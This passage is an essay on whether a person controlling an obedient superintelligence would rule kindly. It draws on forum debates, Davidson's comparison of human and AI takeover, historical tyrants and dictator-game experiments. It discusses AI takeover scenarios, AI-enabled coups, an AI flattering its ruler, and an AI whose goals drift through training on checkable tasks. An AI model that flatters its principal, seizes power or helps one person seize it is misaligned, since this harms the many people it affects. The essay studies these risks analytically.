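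Kaj Sotala replied that people who hate don't need a theory to want someone to suffer. In his example, someone obsessed with Bob would put him through the worst pain possible, be furious that he wasn't in more, and then make copies of Bob to increase the suffering. No number of copies would be enough, because none would relieve the original anger. Sotala also thinks a dictator loses his incentive to stay sane once he feels secure. If so, the sound mind that Habryka's argument relies on may last only while the ruler has rivals.

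Habryka said this sounded like a compulsion that people wouldn't endorse once they had thought about it. Sotala agreed that some would be happy to be rid of it, but said others would notice that Bob would suffer less if they stopped hating him. Those people would make sure to reflect in a way that couldn't weaken the hatred.

Another commenter thought Habryka had misunderstood people who enjoy torture. Such people might find beauty and variety in it, as others do in art, and want the people they love to enjoy it too. They would then want more of it as they grew richer. Habryka agreed that this case is much trickier and repeated that it is rare.

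A ruler who feels neither hatred nor pleasure may still want people to suffer if he thinks they deserve it. A religious zealot's wish to see sinners in hell might outlast his faith. Habryka doubts that this would happen often, because true beliefs are so useful that almost nobody would choose to keep false ones about important matters. But a zealot who has lost his faith may have no false beliefs about the facts. One commenter pointed out that anyone who commands a superintelligence is practically a god. If the zealot still thinks that a god may send people to hell, he can conclude that he may do so himself.

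Kinder people might do something similar. One of Herd's readers joked that a world created by good people would have no torture, only incentives for bad people to fix themselves, and that if the incentives made bad people's lives hell, they would have freely chosen it.

### Whether safety improves people

Herd's main argument is that secure power "purifies" a ruler. He thinks people's behaviour depends largely on the circumstances they believe they are in, and that this behaviour shapes their character over the years. In his view, competition and fear make people worse, and every ruler so far has had to live with both, often knowing that losing power could mean torture and death for the whole family. A ruler with secure power and a loyal superintelligence would be safer than anyone has ever been, so Herd expects her to behave better and eventually to become a better person.

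He means that a ruler's beliefs and values become more coherent, which he calls very good if they lean towards goodwill and very bad if they lean the other way. So the claim depends heavily on how many people lean towards goodwill. Herd thinks nearly everyone does, including most people whom psychologists would call psychopaths. He predicts a good to very good outcome in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, with a substantial chance of something close to the best possible.

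Herd thinks the typical ruler would eventually want freedom and well-being for everyone else while keeping a large share for her own projects. People might have to celebrate her every week and hold a festival for her every year, but he expects the festival to have good food. He doubts that many people can hold a grudge for centuries, though nobody has lived long enough to test this. He says that he is very uncertain and that the psychological evidence for his view is indirect.

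He developed the argument in a debate with a writer who posts as cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about ten rounds over a month, each revising his statement in response to the other's. They still disagreed when they were both ready to stop and publish.

cousin_it argues that subjects have usually had it worse when power was more absolute, and that one ruler may treat different peoples very differently according to how much power he has over them. Herd's ruler would have no need to exploit anyone, because machines would do all the work. But cousin_it thinks it can also be dangerous to be no use to the powerful, as Native Americans were to the early United States. A ruler with galaxies to spare might well want to fill them with happy creatures. He could design new ones that he liked better than the people he already had.

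*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* allows for this and does not treat it as a failure. Habryka expects most rulers to want a world full of flourishing beings, who might be copies of the ruler, his children or strange new minds with something human about them. The future Habryka considers good could be the same one cousin_it considers bad. It may satisfy a reader who wants to know whether the universe will contain anything worthwhile, but the prime minister's subjects may die before it arrives.

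Some of Herd's critics doubt that safety has the effect he claims. One pointed out that many people are already mostly safe from physical danger and still worry about what others think of them. A dictator with this worry would want to control what people said and believed. Herd replied that this fear is much milder than the fear of torture, and that it might even help, because the simplest way to win people's good opinion is to give them good lives. He granted that a ruler could have the AI make everyone adore her instead. Many of her subjects would surely consider this very harmful, but Herd didn't think it necessarily would be.

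Another critic argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something in their lives hurts, and many try entertainment and shopping before they do the hard work of changing. A superintelligence could provide entertainment whose effect never wore off. The critic gave the example of a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces difficulties only when he requests them. He probably wouldn't grow up to be the best version of himself.

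The same critic described Herd's ruler as someone with a small, constant chance each day of asking the AI to help her become wiser. If the chance is one in a thousand, she has a 97 per cent chance of having asked within ten years. But on any of those days she might instead make a request that changed her so much that she would never ask. If the chance of that is three in a thousand, the harmful request comes first about three times in four, and another million years of life would not change those odds. The numbers are invented to illustrate that a long life helps only if the ruler avoids irreversible mistakes while she is still unwise.

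### What a truthful AI would tell her

Herd thinks honest advice would help the ruler avoid these mistakes. She will hear people call her a tyrant and a buffoon, and will almost certainly ask her AI whether they have a point. If she doesn't want to hear the answer, she can order the AI to be gentler, but she will remember giving the order. Ordinary self-deception is easier because people mostly do it without noticing. Herd also thinks the sort of person who seizes control of the world would consider such an order a sign of weakness.

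cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept an honest AI in the first place. Rulers have always liked yes-men, and he cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not let its AI restrict what the government does. If engineers build the AI to flatter, the ruler never has to ask for flattery and has nothing embarrassing to remember. Herd's answer is that an AI has to distinguish truth from fantasy to invent things and plan well, so one that flattered people without knowing it would be a weak sort of superintelligence. This is a good reason to think that the AI would know the truth, but it could know the truth and still flatter her. In a footnote, Herd accepts that leaders collect flatterers, avoid people who raise painful questions, and may well tell their AI to be sycophantic.

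Even an AI that never says anything false has to choose what to bring up. One of Herd's critics imagined an AI that favored consistency and would point out when the ruler contradicted what she had said the day before. Another AI might tell her, just as truthfully, that she would feel happier and more fulfilled if she read up on Confucianism, Christianity, or Scientology. Since the end of her reflection may depend on what she hears first, the AI's tendencies could influence her final values as much as her own character does. Those tendencies come from whoever trained the AI, so some of the ruler's influence over the outcome might shift to its developers.

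### Locking the door early

Zach Stein-Perlman, another of Habryka's commenters, said he had no strong view but thought Putin might well not reflect or change his mind on crucial matters, even with a superintelligence that did whatever he said. People dislike changing their minds, and they may stop listening when an AI tells them something weird or implies that they are bad. Habryka had trouble imagining this. He argued that Putin understands the value of intelligence and probably doesn't want to die, that nobody wants to become stupider, and that Putin would have to work at staying the same for thousands of years.

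The answer he got was that Putin could become much cleverer without reconsidering what he wants, and might even work to keep wanting the same things. Suppose the prime minister wants above all for her country to remain Catholic. A future self who had lost her faith would threaten that goal, so by her present values she has good reason to prevent herself from ever losing it.

The reply to Habryka in May used Hitler to show how much could depend on what a ruler gains first. If Hitler gains perfect knowledge first, he learns that the things he blamed on the Jews had other causes, gives up his antisemitism in embarrassment, and wipes everyone's memory of it. But if he first gains control over his own mind, he may realise that learning could change his values, and fix his Nazi ideals in place before he learns anything else.

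One reader objected that this would be pointless, because Hitler hated Jews for the harm he believed they were causing, and nobody gains by turning a means into a permanent goal. This would be a good argument to put to Hitler after he had learned the facts. Before that, he would not know that his hatred rested on a mistake, and he would see it as worth protecting.

Herd considers it strange for anyone with secure power to lock in their values, since it means giving up freedom. He expects a ruler to consult her AI before making any permanent change to herself. Consulting it would protect her from changes that are foolish by her own standards. But a devout ruler's standards do not make it foolish to lock in her faith, so an AI that advised her by those standards might help her do it well.

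There are gentler ways to guard against change. One reader wanted his mind reset to its present state if the universe ever filled up with paperclips or torture chambers, so that he could reconsider what had gone wrong. Another suggestion was to try each change for a while, then return to the old self, who would read the record and decide whether to adopt the change. Short trials would catch sudden blunders before they did much damage, but only long ones would reveal a slow drift over thousands of small changes. A cruel ruler could use the same precautions equally well to avoid becoming kind.

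### How far a little goodwill goes

Herd told one critic that the ruler doesn't need to improve morally at all. If she cares about people's well-being even slightly more than she wants them to suffer, she will probably just tell her AI to make their lives better. Doing so would use almost none of her resources, and there is a limit to how many galaxies one person can enjoy.

To see when this works, suppose a ruler has *R* = 1,000,000 times today's world output. She spends *x* on her own projects and *y* on everyone else, both in units of today's output. She gives everyone else's welfare a weight of only *a* = 0.001, and her own projects get the other 0.999. Suppose also that both have logarithmic value, so that each doubling of the money adds the same amount. She then chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

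(1 − *a*) ln *x* + *a* ln *y*.

At the best split, one more unit is worth the same to her whether she keeps it or gives it away, so (1 − *a*)/*x* = *a*/*y*. Since *x* + *y* = *R*, *y* = *aR* = 1,000. A ruler who hardly cares about other people therefore still gives them a thousand times today's world output.

Now suppose that her own projects have linear value, so that every extra unit is worth as much to her as the last. She maximises

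(1 − *a*) *x* + *a* ln *y*,

and the best split is *y* = *a*/(1 − *a*), or about 0.001. The rest of humanity has to share a thousandth of today's output. Someone who lives on $10,000 a year now would have to live on $10. *R* has dropped out of the answer, so they would get no more if she were a billion times richer. Even if she gave their welfare the same weight as her own projects, they would get only what the world produces today.

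The result changes again if it is her concern for others that never runs out:

| Value of her own projects | Value of others' welfare | Others receive (today's output = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Linear | 999,001 |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 1,000 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 0.001 |
| Linear | Linear | 0 |

Her goodwill has the same weight in every row, yet what other people get ranges from nothing to nearly everything. The amounts are illustrative and depend on the scale on which she values her projects. But they show that a ruler's kindness may matter less than whether her other wants have a limit. She would probably want only so many palaces, but she may always want more shrines.

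Ruthenis gave Habryka a less extravagant example of an unlimited want. A selfish dictator may see no reason to create a great civilisation. He could store nearly all the resources within reach to live as long as possible, and keep a small group of people around him who live and die at his whim. Habryka replied that almost everyone wants children, who will want children of their own, and that this alone would eventually fill the universe. But those people would be the dictator's descendants, and he might still leave nothing for his subjects.

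Rivalry could have the same effect on a ruler with modest tastes. cousin_it argues that competition can use up any amount of resources, because a ruler who holds some back loses to one who doesn't. If several rulers have superintelligences, each may spend everything on weapons, and the ones who care least about ordinary people will tend to win. Herd thinks such a contest would be short, and that even 1 per cent of such vast wealth would make everyone richer than ever before. He may be right about the 1 per cent, but someone would still have to decide to spend it that way.

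The calculation also treats everyone else as one group. Herd accepts that a ruler may bear grudges against particular people or types of people, but he expects her feelings to be kind on average. They could be kind on average even if she loved nine-tenths of her subjects and wanted the other tenth in prison, but that would not help the people she imprisoned.

### Weighing the worst case

Herd's optimism leaves a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a truly horrible ruler. Whether that is an acceptable risk depends on how bad her rule would be. Count an empty universe as 0, a good outcome as 1 and a cruel one as −*k*. If the chance of a cruel outcome is *p*, the gamble is better than an empty universe when

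(1 − *p*) − *pk* > 0, or *k* < (1 − *p*)/*p*.

At a 10 per cent risk, *k* has to be below 9, so the cruel future must be less than nine times as bad as the good one is good. At 1 per cent, the limit is 99, and at Habryka's 3 per cent for Putin, it is about 32. This too is only an illustration, since it treats every ruler who isn't cruel as a complete success.

People disagree widely about *k*. Habryka tries to keep it small with his argument about Bob, because a few thousand victims count for little beside trillions of happy people if one simply adds everyone up. One commenter refused to add people up this way and would rather have no future at all than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics allows. For him, *k* has no upper limit, and no risk is small enough to accept. But he also thought the wishes of people who already exist should count. If they would choose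 to take the risk without knowing who would suffer, he could accept their choice, especially if anyone could opt out.

An empty universe is also only one of the alternatives. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares a human seizing the world with an AI doing so by itself. He begins with the average person and the average AI, and prefers the AI. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, while companies mostly reward their AIs for being helpful and kind. In early 2025, he considered existing AIs nicer and more honest than most people.

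But an average person or AI wouldn't seize the world. If an AI takes over, its training has evidently gone wrong, and Davidson is much less sure what a badly trained AI would want than what a bad person would. He therefore worries more about AI than the comparison of averages would suggest. This worry is somewhat reduced because the AI's engineers may have given it decent goals even though they failed to teach it to cooperate and respect the law.

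Davidson expects the humans who would seize the world to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people). Humans can also be sadistic and vengeful, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be. Davidson accepts, as Habryka does, that such people often behave badly only as a means to something else, and may behave better once their power is secure. He also thinks a human ruler would be more likely than an AI to make an enormous mistake, unless the ruler listened to his own AI. On balance, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

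Davidson sees a weakness in his own case. Companies increasingly train AI on tasks such as writing software, where a program checks the result. An AI that learned most of its drives this way might care about finishing projects on time and wasting nothing, and it could leave the future with almost nothing that humans value. Commenters on a forum version of the note, *human takeover might be worse than ai takeover*, raised this concern. One thought Davidson would be right if alignment turned out to be easy and wrong if it turned out to be hard, because a takeover would then be more likely and an AI that took over would have worse values. Another thought a human takeover would probably be better, but was very uncertain.

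The earlier inequality can show what this disagreement is about. If an AI takeover is worth *v* on the same scale, a human ruler is the better bet only when

*k* < (1 − *p* − *v*)/*p*.

With *v* = 0.3, the limits fall from 9 to 6 and from 99 to 69. With *v* = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, the limit is 0, so a human ruler can't do better than the AI even if the bad outcome is no worse than an empty universe. Habryka expects today's AI systems, left to develop without human supervision, to end up with values far from human ones, which would put *v* near 0. Davidson's *v* is much higher, so the two could make opposite choices between a human ruler and an AI even if they agreed about every human ruler.

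Herd also considers an alternative in which many people each have an AI that can invent new weapons. He thinks this would be safe only if defence beat attack in every field, since a single exception could cause a catastrophe. Otherwise someone would have to watch everybody all the time, and would then have the concentrated power that sharing out AI was meant to prevent. cousin_it replies that defences improve along with weapons, so if one person makes a virus in a basement, another person's AI can find the cure. He would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed human morality and not one person's orders. Herd agrees that either would be better than a single ruler.

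These arguments could also affect who ends up in power. Habryka objects to rushing out American AI before China can build one that serves Xi Jinping, because he thinks a badly built AI is worse than a well-built one in the wrong hands. A government that believed him would have less reason to hurry. But an ambitious politician would also meet less resistance if everyone expected him to rule well. Habryka therefore makes an exception for people who endanger everyone in their race for control. He suggests that it might be right to commit in advance to destroying everything rather than letting them take control.

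## What the record of past rulers shows

Habryka, Herd and Davidson are guessing how people would behave once nothing threatened them. No ruler has been in that position, but many have had great power over people who couldn't resist. Some did harm because they believed false things, others because they had something to gain, and a few seem to have wanted the harm itself. These motives matter because a superintelligence could correct a ruler's false beliefs and make exploitation pointless, but might leave her basic wants as they were.

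### Why rulers neglect most of their subjects

Selectorate theory explains rulers' conduct by their incentives. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith popularized it in *The Dictator's Handbook*, and *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) gives a short version. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing in the privileges he hands out. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support he needs. The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in power, and after that to control as much money as they can.

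Suppose a country has a million people and its ruler has a million coins. If he spends them on roads and clean water, each person gets a benefit worth 5 coins. He could instead divide the coins among the backers he needs.

| Backers he needs | Coins for each if he pays them off | Benefit to each from public works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 200,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 5 |

A ruler who needs the support of only a hundred generals would be foolish to build roads, because a rival could promise the generals that money instead. If he needs the support of half the population, he has to build roads, because he can't afford to bribe that many people properly. These incentives are the same whether he is kind or cruel.

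A ruler with few backers can also keep much of the money. A general who helps a rival to power can't be sure of a place in the new government. If the rival picks his hundred backers at random from a selectorate of 100,000, the general has a one in a thousand chance of being among them, so he will stay loyal to the current ruler for far less than 10,000 coins.

In the theory, the ruler can spend the rest however he likes, including on the poor, but Bueno de Mesquita thinks few autocrats do. He names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as exceptions, and says that others, such as Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, seem simply to have looted the state. He puts Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro in a third group of rulers who seem to have sincerely wanted to help the poor but had bad ideas about how to do it.

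A prime minister with a superintelligence wouldn't need a coalition of supporters. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize power, points out that even today's dictators rely on other people, whereas an AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader. Selectorate theory implies that such a leader could spend everything as she pleased, but it doesn't predict what she would spend it on.

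### One king and two countries

Leopold II of Belgium ruled two countries at once, under very different constraints. A constitution and an elected parliament limited his power as king of Belgium, from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where he answered to nobody.

In Belgium he supported a large programme of public works to reduce unemployment. He backed an 1889 law that banned employers from hiring children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours a day. He helped extend the vote to all men, although he openly regretted that the constitution limited his power.

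In the Congo, Leopold set quotas for rubber and had an armed force, the Force Publique, collect it. Its men earned low wages and made most of their money from commissions. They beat, maimed and killed villagers who failed to deliver, and cut off hands as proof of how many supposed rebels they had killed. As many as ten million people may have died. Bueno de Mesquita notes that Leopold was already committing atrocities in the Congo when he championed public works in Belgium in 1886.

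He concludes that the Congo comes closest to showing the real Leopold, because Leopold chose how to govern there but inherited the Belgian constitution. Leopold may also have sincerely wished the Belgians well, since even a hostile biographer thought he favoured relieving misery at home throughout his life. If so, he was "well-meaning" in the sense the optimistic argument requires, which is only having some goodwill towards others, but that goodwill did not help the Congolese.

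Racism is an obvious explanation for the difference. Bueno de Mesquita tests it by looking at Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, but he also depended on a few backers, stole on a vast scale and had hundreds of thousands of people killed. So a ruler doesn't need to be a racist to plunder the Congo, though racism may still have made a difference to Leopold, who seems to have killed many times more people.

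False beliefs probably played some part. Pallotta (2026) lists the self-deceit of imperialists among the reasons Belgium could exploit the Congolese. Leopold never set foot in the Congo, which must have made self-deceit easier. But reports of the atrocities circulated for years before the Belgian parliament and foreign opinion forced him to give up the colony. He resembles Bram, who sold the peasants' grain to pay for an opera house, more than Ada, who sent it back as soon as she learned how large the harvest really was.

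Fear doesn't explain much either. Losing the Congo would have cost Leopold a fortune, but he would have kept his life and his Belgian throne. Herd's claim that secure power improves people depends on fear having made past rulers worse, so it doesn't fit this case well.

Greed explains Leopold's conduct better, which somewhat supports the optimist's view. A superintelligence could make rubber without villagers' labor, so Leopold would have had no reason to set quotas. It is less clear that he would have done anything for the Congolese, since when he had the money to build them roads, he built only the ones that carried rubber to market.

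### The invented harvests

Mao's Great Leap Forward is strong historical evidence that false beliefs can kill millions of people. *China's Great Leap Forward* (Association for Asian Studies) describes it as a campaign, begun in 1958, to outproduce Britain and reach communism before the Soviet Union did. The government moved peasants into communes and set impossible targets. Frightened or ambitious officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state used their figures to decide how much grain to take. The encyclopedia entry *Great Leap Forward* gives estimates of 15 to 55 million deaths.

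Officials misled Mao even in his home town, according to Thayer Watkins's history of the campaign. But in early 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, travelled to Hunan, found conditions grave and concluded that the production figures were inflated. Chen Yun, another senior leader, found much the same in Henan. *The Great Famine* says that Mao showed considerable concern then, but that a revolt in Tibet distracted him and the policy stayed in place.

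That July, at a party conference in Lushan, Peng described the campaign's failings in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter among the other leaders and turned on Peng. The party denounced Peng and those who agreed with him as an anti-Party group and removed him from power. A participant whose memoir appears in Time's *No Dissent* had expected the meeting to moderate the policy, but the policy moved further left. Officials now had even more reason to lie about the harvest. The Association for Asian Studies puts the deaths at about 30 million and dates them to 1960–1962, after Mao had read the letter.

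Mao still had false beliefs after Lushan. Peng's criticism of the campaign happened to coincide with Soviet criticism, and Watkins says Mao suspected Peng of colluding with the Soviets. This mistaken suspicion helped preserve Mao's false belief about the grain. He would probably have changed course if he had fully accepted the facts, since he gained nothing from the famine, and in 1961 his government began importing grain and retreated from much of the programme. It therefore seems that most of the deaths would not have happened without his errors.

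But even if Peng had been a Soviet agent, the granaries would still have been empty. Mao could have sent people he trusted to check. A ruler who cared more about the peasants than about his own authority would have done so, even while arresting Peng. Mao was partly responsible for his own ignorance in 1960, because he had shown every official in China what happened to people who reported bad news.

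An AI would have helped with the officials, because it could have estimated the harvest from satellite pictures and wouldn't have been afraid to report it. Mao would also have had less reason to suspect it of plotting, since it would have had no army and no friends in Moscow. But if he couldn't bear to hear that he had been wrong, he could have told it to stop reporting on grain.

### When killing was the aim

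Unlike Mao, who didn't set out to starve the peasants, the Nazis intended to get rid of the Jews, and they murdered about six million of them. Their reasons were full of factual errors, such as the claims that Jews had caused Germany's defeat in 1918 and that a Jewish conspiracy controlled both international finance and Soviet communism. One writer discussing Habryka's view imagined an all-knowing Hitler giving up his antisemitism in embarrassment.

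The real Hitler dismissed evidence against his beliefs. In 1921, *The Times* of London showed that *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the supposed minutes of a Jewish plot to rule the world, were a forgery. Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that complaints about the forgery in a German newspaper, which he thought the conspirators owned, were the best proof that the document was genuine. A superintelligence he trusted might have had more success correcting him, especially if it had reached him early.

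Unlike Leopold's men, who killed people to get rubber, the Nazis were by 1941 willing to give up skilled labour they badly needed for the war in order to kill Jews. That November, Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states, asked the ministry in Berlin whether he should have all Jews killed regardless of economic interests, such as the army's need for skilled workers in weapons factories. It answered in December that he should disregard those interests.

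Crimes can also make the beliefs behind them true. In October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told party leaders that he had decided to kill Jewish children as well because they would otherwise grow up to take revenge. By then it was reasonable to think some of them would want revenge, because he had murdered their parents, so a truthful adviser would have had no error to correct in that belief.

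The same government murdered more than 70,000 disabled patients in gas chambers in 1940 and 1941. Officials called them a burden and said they would pass on their defects, but nobody blamed them for losing the war or thought they were running a conspiracy. Better knowledge of genetics would have refuted part of the officials' reasoning, but not the judgement that the state may kill people who are of no use to it.

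It is hard to say how much difference corrected facts would have made to the murder of the Jews. Historians disagree about when the Nazi leaders decided on it, and until 1941 they mainly tried to drive Jews out. Without belief in a Jewish conspiracy, the campaign would have lost much of its urgency and probably many of its supporters. But a ruler who wants a racially pure country for its own sake could still want a minority gone after learning that it is harmless. He might use a superintelligence to expel people painlessly instead of killing them, which would be far less terrible but still a disaster for them.

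Himmler also told SS officers that month that they had a moral right and a duty to their people to do what they had done. This fits the argument of the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai that much violence is morally motivated. People who kill for revenge, honour or obedience often feel that they ought to, and would be ashamed not to.

If Fiske and Rai are right, sadistic rulers like Cass are rarer than the amount of violence in history suggests. That supports the optimist against people who fear a sadistic ruler, but it weakens the hope that safety and wealth would end cruelty. A man who robs people because he is poor may stop when he gets rich, but a man who has adulterers stoned because he thinks they deserve it has no such reason to stop. He can also love his family, give to beggars and regard himself as the kindest person he knows. Facts would change his mind if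 he had condemned an innocent woman, but not if she was guilty and he was wrong only about the punishment.

### How much difference a leader makes

Famous tyrants are a poor sample of rulers, and it's easy to find a ruler who fits any theory. Economists have therefore looked for cases where chance changed the ruler. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, because people may kill a leader when the economy is already in trouble. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after.

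Growth changes from year to year anyway, so they had to check whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. Let *σ* be the usual size of the yearly fluctuations, and let *θ* be the effect on growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. If successive leaders' qualities are unrelated, the difference between the two five-year averages has variance

2*σ*²/5 + 2*θ*².

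The first term is noise and the second comes from the leaders. Dividing the whole by the noise gives a ratio *J* = 1 + 5*θ*²/*σ*², so

*θ* = *σ*√((*J* − 1)/5).

Jones and Olken found *J* = 1.31 and *σ* = 6 percentage points, which makes *θ* about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For autocrats, *J* was 1.62 and *θ* about 2.1. An extra 2.1 points of growth a year would make a country about 50% richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. The effect was strongest for autocrats who had no legislature or political party to constrain them.

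Economic growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, with an average change close to zero. In China, it averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent after him. If long rule steadily made leaders worse at managing an economy, growth should have tended to recover most after the longest reigns, but a leader's time in office didn't predict the change. Nor is there any sign that leaders improved with time.

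These results are about leaders in general. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to growth and found that few contributions were statistically significant. So there is good evidence that it matters who rules an autocracy, but growth figures rarely show whether a particular autocrat was a good one.

Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, studied more than 300 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. They started from grades that the American biologist Frederick Adams Woods gave in 1913 to monarchs' intelligence and the condition of their states. The obvious problem is that Woods may have rated a monarch as intelligent because the country did well.

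They got around this by comparing rulers who were more and less inbred. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that it could damage their children's minds, and the eldest son usually inherited the throne whatever his abilities. Charles II of Spain was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. He didn't talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined badly under him. The much less inbred Charles III was one of the most successful kings of his time. If inbreeding affected a state only through its ruler, the differences in ability it caused can be used to measure how rulers' ability affected their states.

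An increase of one standard deviation in a monarch's ability enlarged his state's territory by about 16 per cent and its urban population by about 14 per cent. By measuring territory and urban population directly, Ottinger and Voigtländer checked that their results didn't depend on Woods's judgement of how well each state did. Where parliaments or other institutions seriously limited the monarch, his ability made almost no difference.

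Neither study measures how good a ruler was morally. An autocrat who tortures his critics during an economic boom does well by Jones and Olken's measure. Woods tried to leave moral traits out of his grades for intellect, and the territorial gains that count in a king's favor are usually taken from someone else. The abler monarchs fought fewer foreign wars and tended to improve living conditions, but this may only mean that they were good at governing.

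Even so, both studies suggest that constraints make rulers more alike in what they achieve, and that a ruler's personal qualities matter more without them. The optimist can reasonably reply that if competence was the quality that mattered, a superintelligence would supply it to every ruler, and Charles II would govern as efficiently as Charles III. But rulers would still differ in what they wanted to achieve, and neither study can show by how much.

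### What carries over to secure power

All these rulers grew old, depended on other people and could lose power. None had an adviser who knew nearly everything and had no reason to lie. In comments on *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, his debate with cousin_it, Herd says historical analysis is about what people do with "relative tiny scraps of power and knowledge". He's right that the famine under Mao is not a reason to predict one under the prime minister. Her AI would know the size of the harvest, and it could feed everyone if she let it.

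The incentives behind good government would disappear along with those behind bad government. The Belgians got their child labour law from a king who needed their consent, but the prime minister doesn't need anyone's consent. If her AI has cured ageing, her subjects also can't count on her approaching death to weaken her hold on power. Bueno de Mesquita points out that both Leopold and Mobutu lost the Congo only after people learned that they were dying, when their backers could no longer count on being paid.

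Leopold's case also shows how hard it is to judge a future ruler by her record. A Belgian who knew him only from his speeches about the working class would have thought him a decent man. According to selectorate theory, new autocrats also have reason to behave like democrats for their first year or two, until their position is safe. A politician's kindness before she controls a superintelligence is therefore weak evidence of what she will do afterwards. Cruelty is also weak evidence, as Habryka says, when a ruler needed it to survive.

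The Nazi case is weakened the least, because fear and scarcity don't explain why a government would kill workers it needed. It shows that people who want to kill for other reasons can reach power and find thousands of others to help them, though the prime minister wouldn't need helpers. But we can't infer from one regime how common such aims are among people who might control a superintelligence. Historians can't simply count the rulers who had them either, because many may have lacked the means to act on them.

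## Experiments on power, generosity and cruelty

Historians can study only the few people who gained great power, but psychologists and economists can give ordinary volunteers control over something small and see what they do with it.

The simplest of these experiments is the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player, the dictator, some money, say $10, and pairs him with a stranger. The dictator can send the stranger all of it, some of it or none. The stranger has to accept the result and can't retaliate, and the dictator can't lose his position, so for a few minutes he has secure power on a very small scale.

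*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred of these experiments. On average, dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, so the others gave about 44 per cent on average.

If the prime minister gave her subjects 28 per cent of what her AI could produce, they would be richer than anyone alive today. But more than a third of dictators in the experiments gave nothing, and she might do the same. That would be much more serious than in a laboratory, where the stranger still goes home with whatever he brought, because people whose ruler owns all the farmland may starve.

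### What makes dictators generous

In a related experiment, the ultimatum game, the stranger can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. People usually offer around 40 per cent. Some of the fairness people show in ordinary bargaining therefore seems to be caution, which the prime minister doesn't need because her subjects can't reject her offers. Herd could reply that his claim is about decades of safety, which might change a person in ways that a few safe minutes can't.

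People give about half as much when even the experimenters can't tell who gave what. They give more when they know something about the recipient. When Charness and Gneezy (2006) told dictators the recipient's family name, the average gift rose from 18 to 27 per cent. When Bohnet and Frey (1999) let dictators see the recipients and learn a little about them, the average gift rose to 52 per cent, and about 40 per cent of dictators gave away more than half. A ruler will never meet most of her subjects, but her AI could introduce her to as many as she liked.

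The available choices also affect how much dictators give. In the standard game, keeping everything is the meanest thing a dictator can do, and some people may give a little just to avoid doing it. Other versions also let the dictator take some of the stranger's own money. Engel reported that this option had no significant effect on giving. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's analysis and found it robust in general, except that dictators who could take gave noticeably less. The versions that allow taking are closer to a ruler's position, since a ruler can always take from others.

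### Leaders who can take more

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested whether people take more as their power grows. They randomly made some Swiss business students leaders and let each leader choose how to pay himself and his followers. In their second experiment, the main choices were worth this many points, at about two cents a point:

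| Followers | Choice | Leader gets | Each follower gets | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Default | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| One | Selfish | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Three | Default | 100 | 70 | 310 |
| Three | Selfish | 150 | 50 | 300 |
| Three | Very selfish | 250 | 10 | 280 |

Leaders could also give up 10 points to make everyone's pay equal. The selfish choices always cost the followers more than the leader gained.

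In the first experiment, 162 leaders each made a single decision. Leaders with one follower and no "very selfish" option had a 39 per cent chance of choosing selfishly. Adding two followers raised this to 61 per cent, and adding the "very selfish" option instead raised it to 59 per cent. With both changes, the chance was 78 per cent.

The second experiment tested whether people would break a rule they had just endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the experimenters asked the students what a responsible leader should do. Only 3 per cent picked the selfish choice, and the experimenters told everyone the result. The leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages. Some had one follower throughout, while others gained two more followers in the second stage and the "very selfish" option in the third.

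Among leaders who hadn't endorsed selfishness beforehand, 81 per cent of those with extra power chose selfishly at least once after the first stage, compared with 53 per cent of those without it. The chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 25 to 39 per cent as his power grew. For leaders whose power stayed the same, it remained at about 14 per cent.

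Bendahan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of what a leader wants. Let *x* be how much he takes, *n* the most that other people consider acceptable, and *l* his gain from each unit. If he starts with *L*, his satisfaction is

*L* + *lx* − *θ*(*p*) max(*x* − *n*, 0).

The last term is his discomfort at taking more than is acceptable. Each unit past that limit adds *θ*(*p*) of discomfort, which they expect to shrink as his power *p* grows. At the limit, he keeps taking only if *l* is greater than *θ*(*p*). For example, if each unit brings him 5 and adds 6 of discomfort, he stops, but if power reduces the discomfort to 4, he takes as much as he can.

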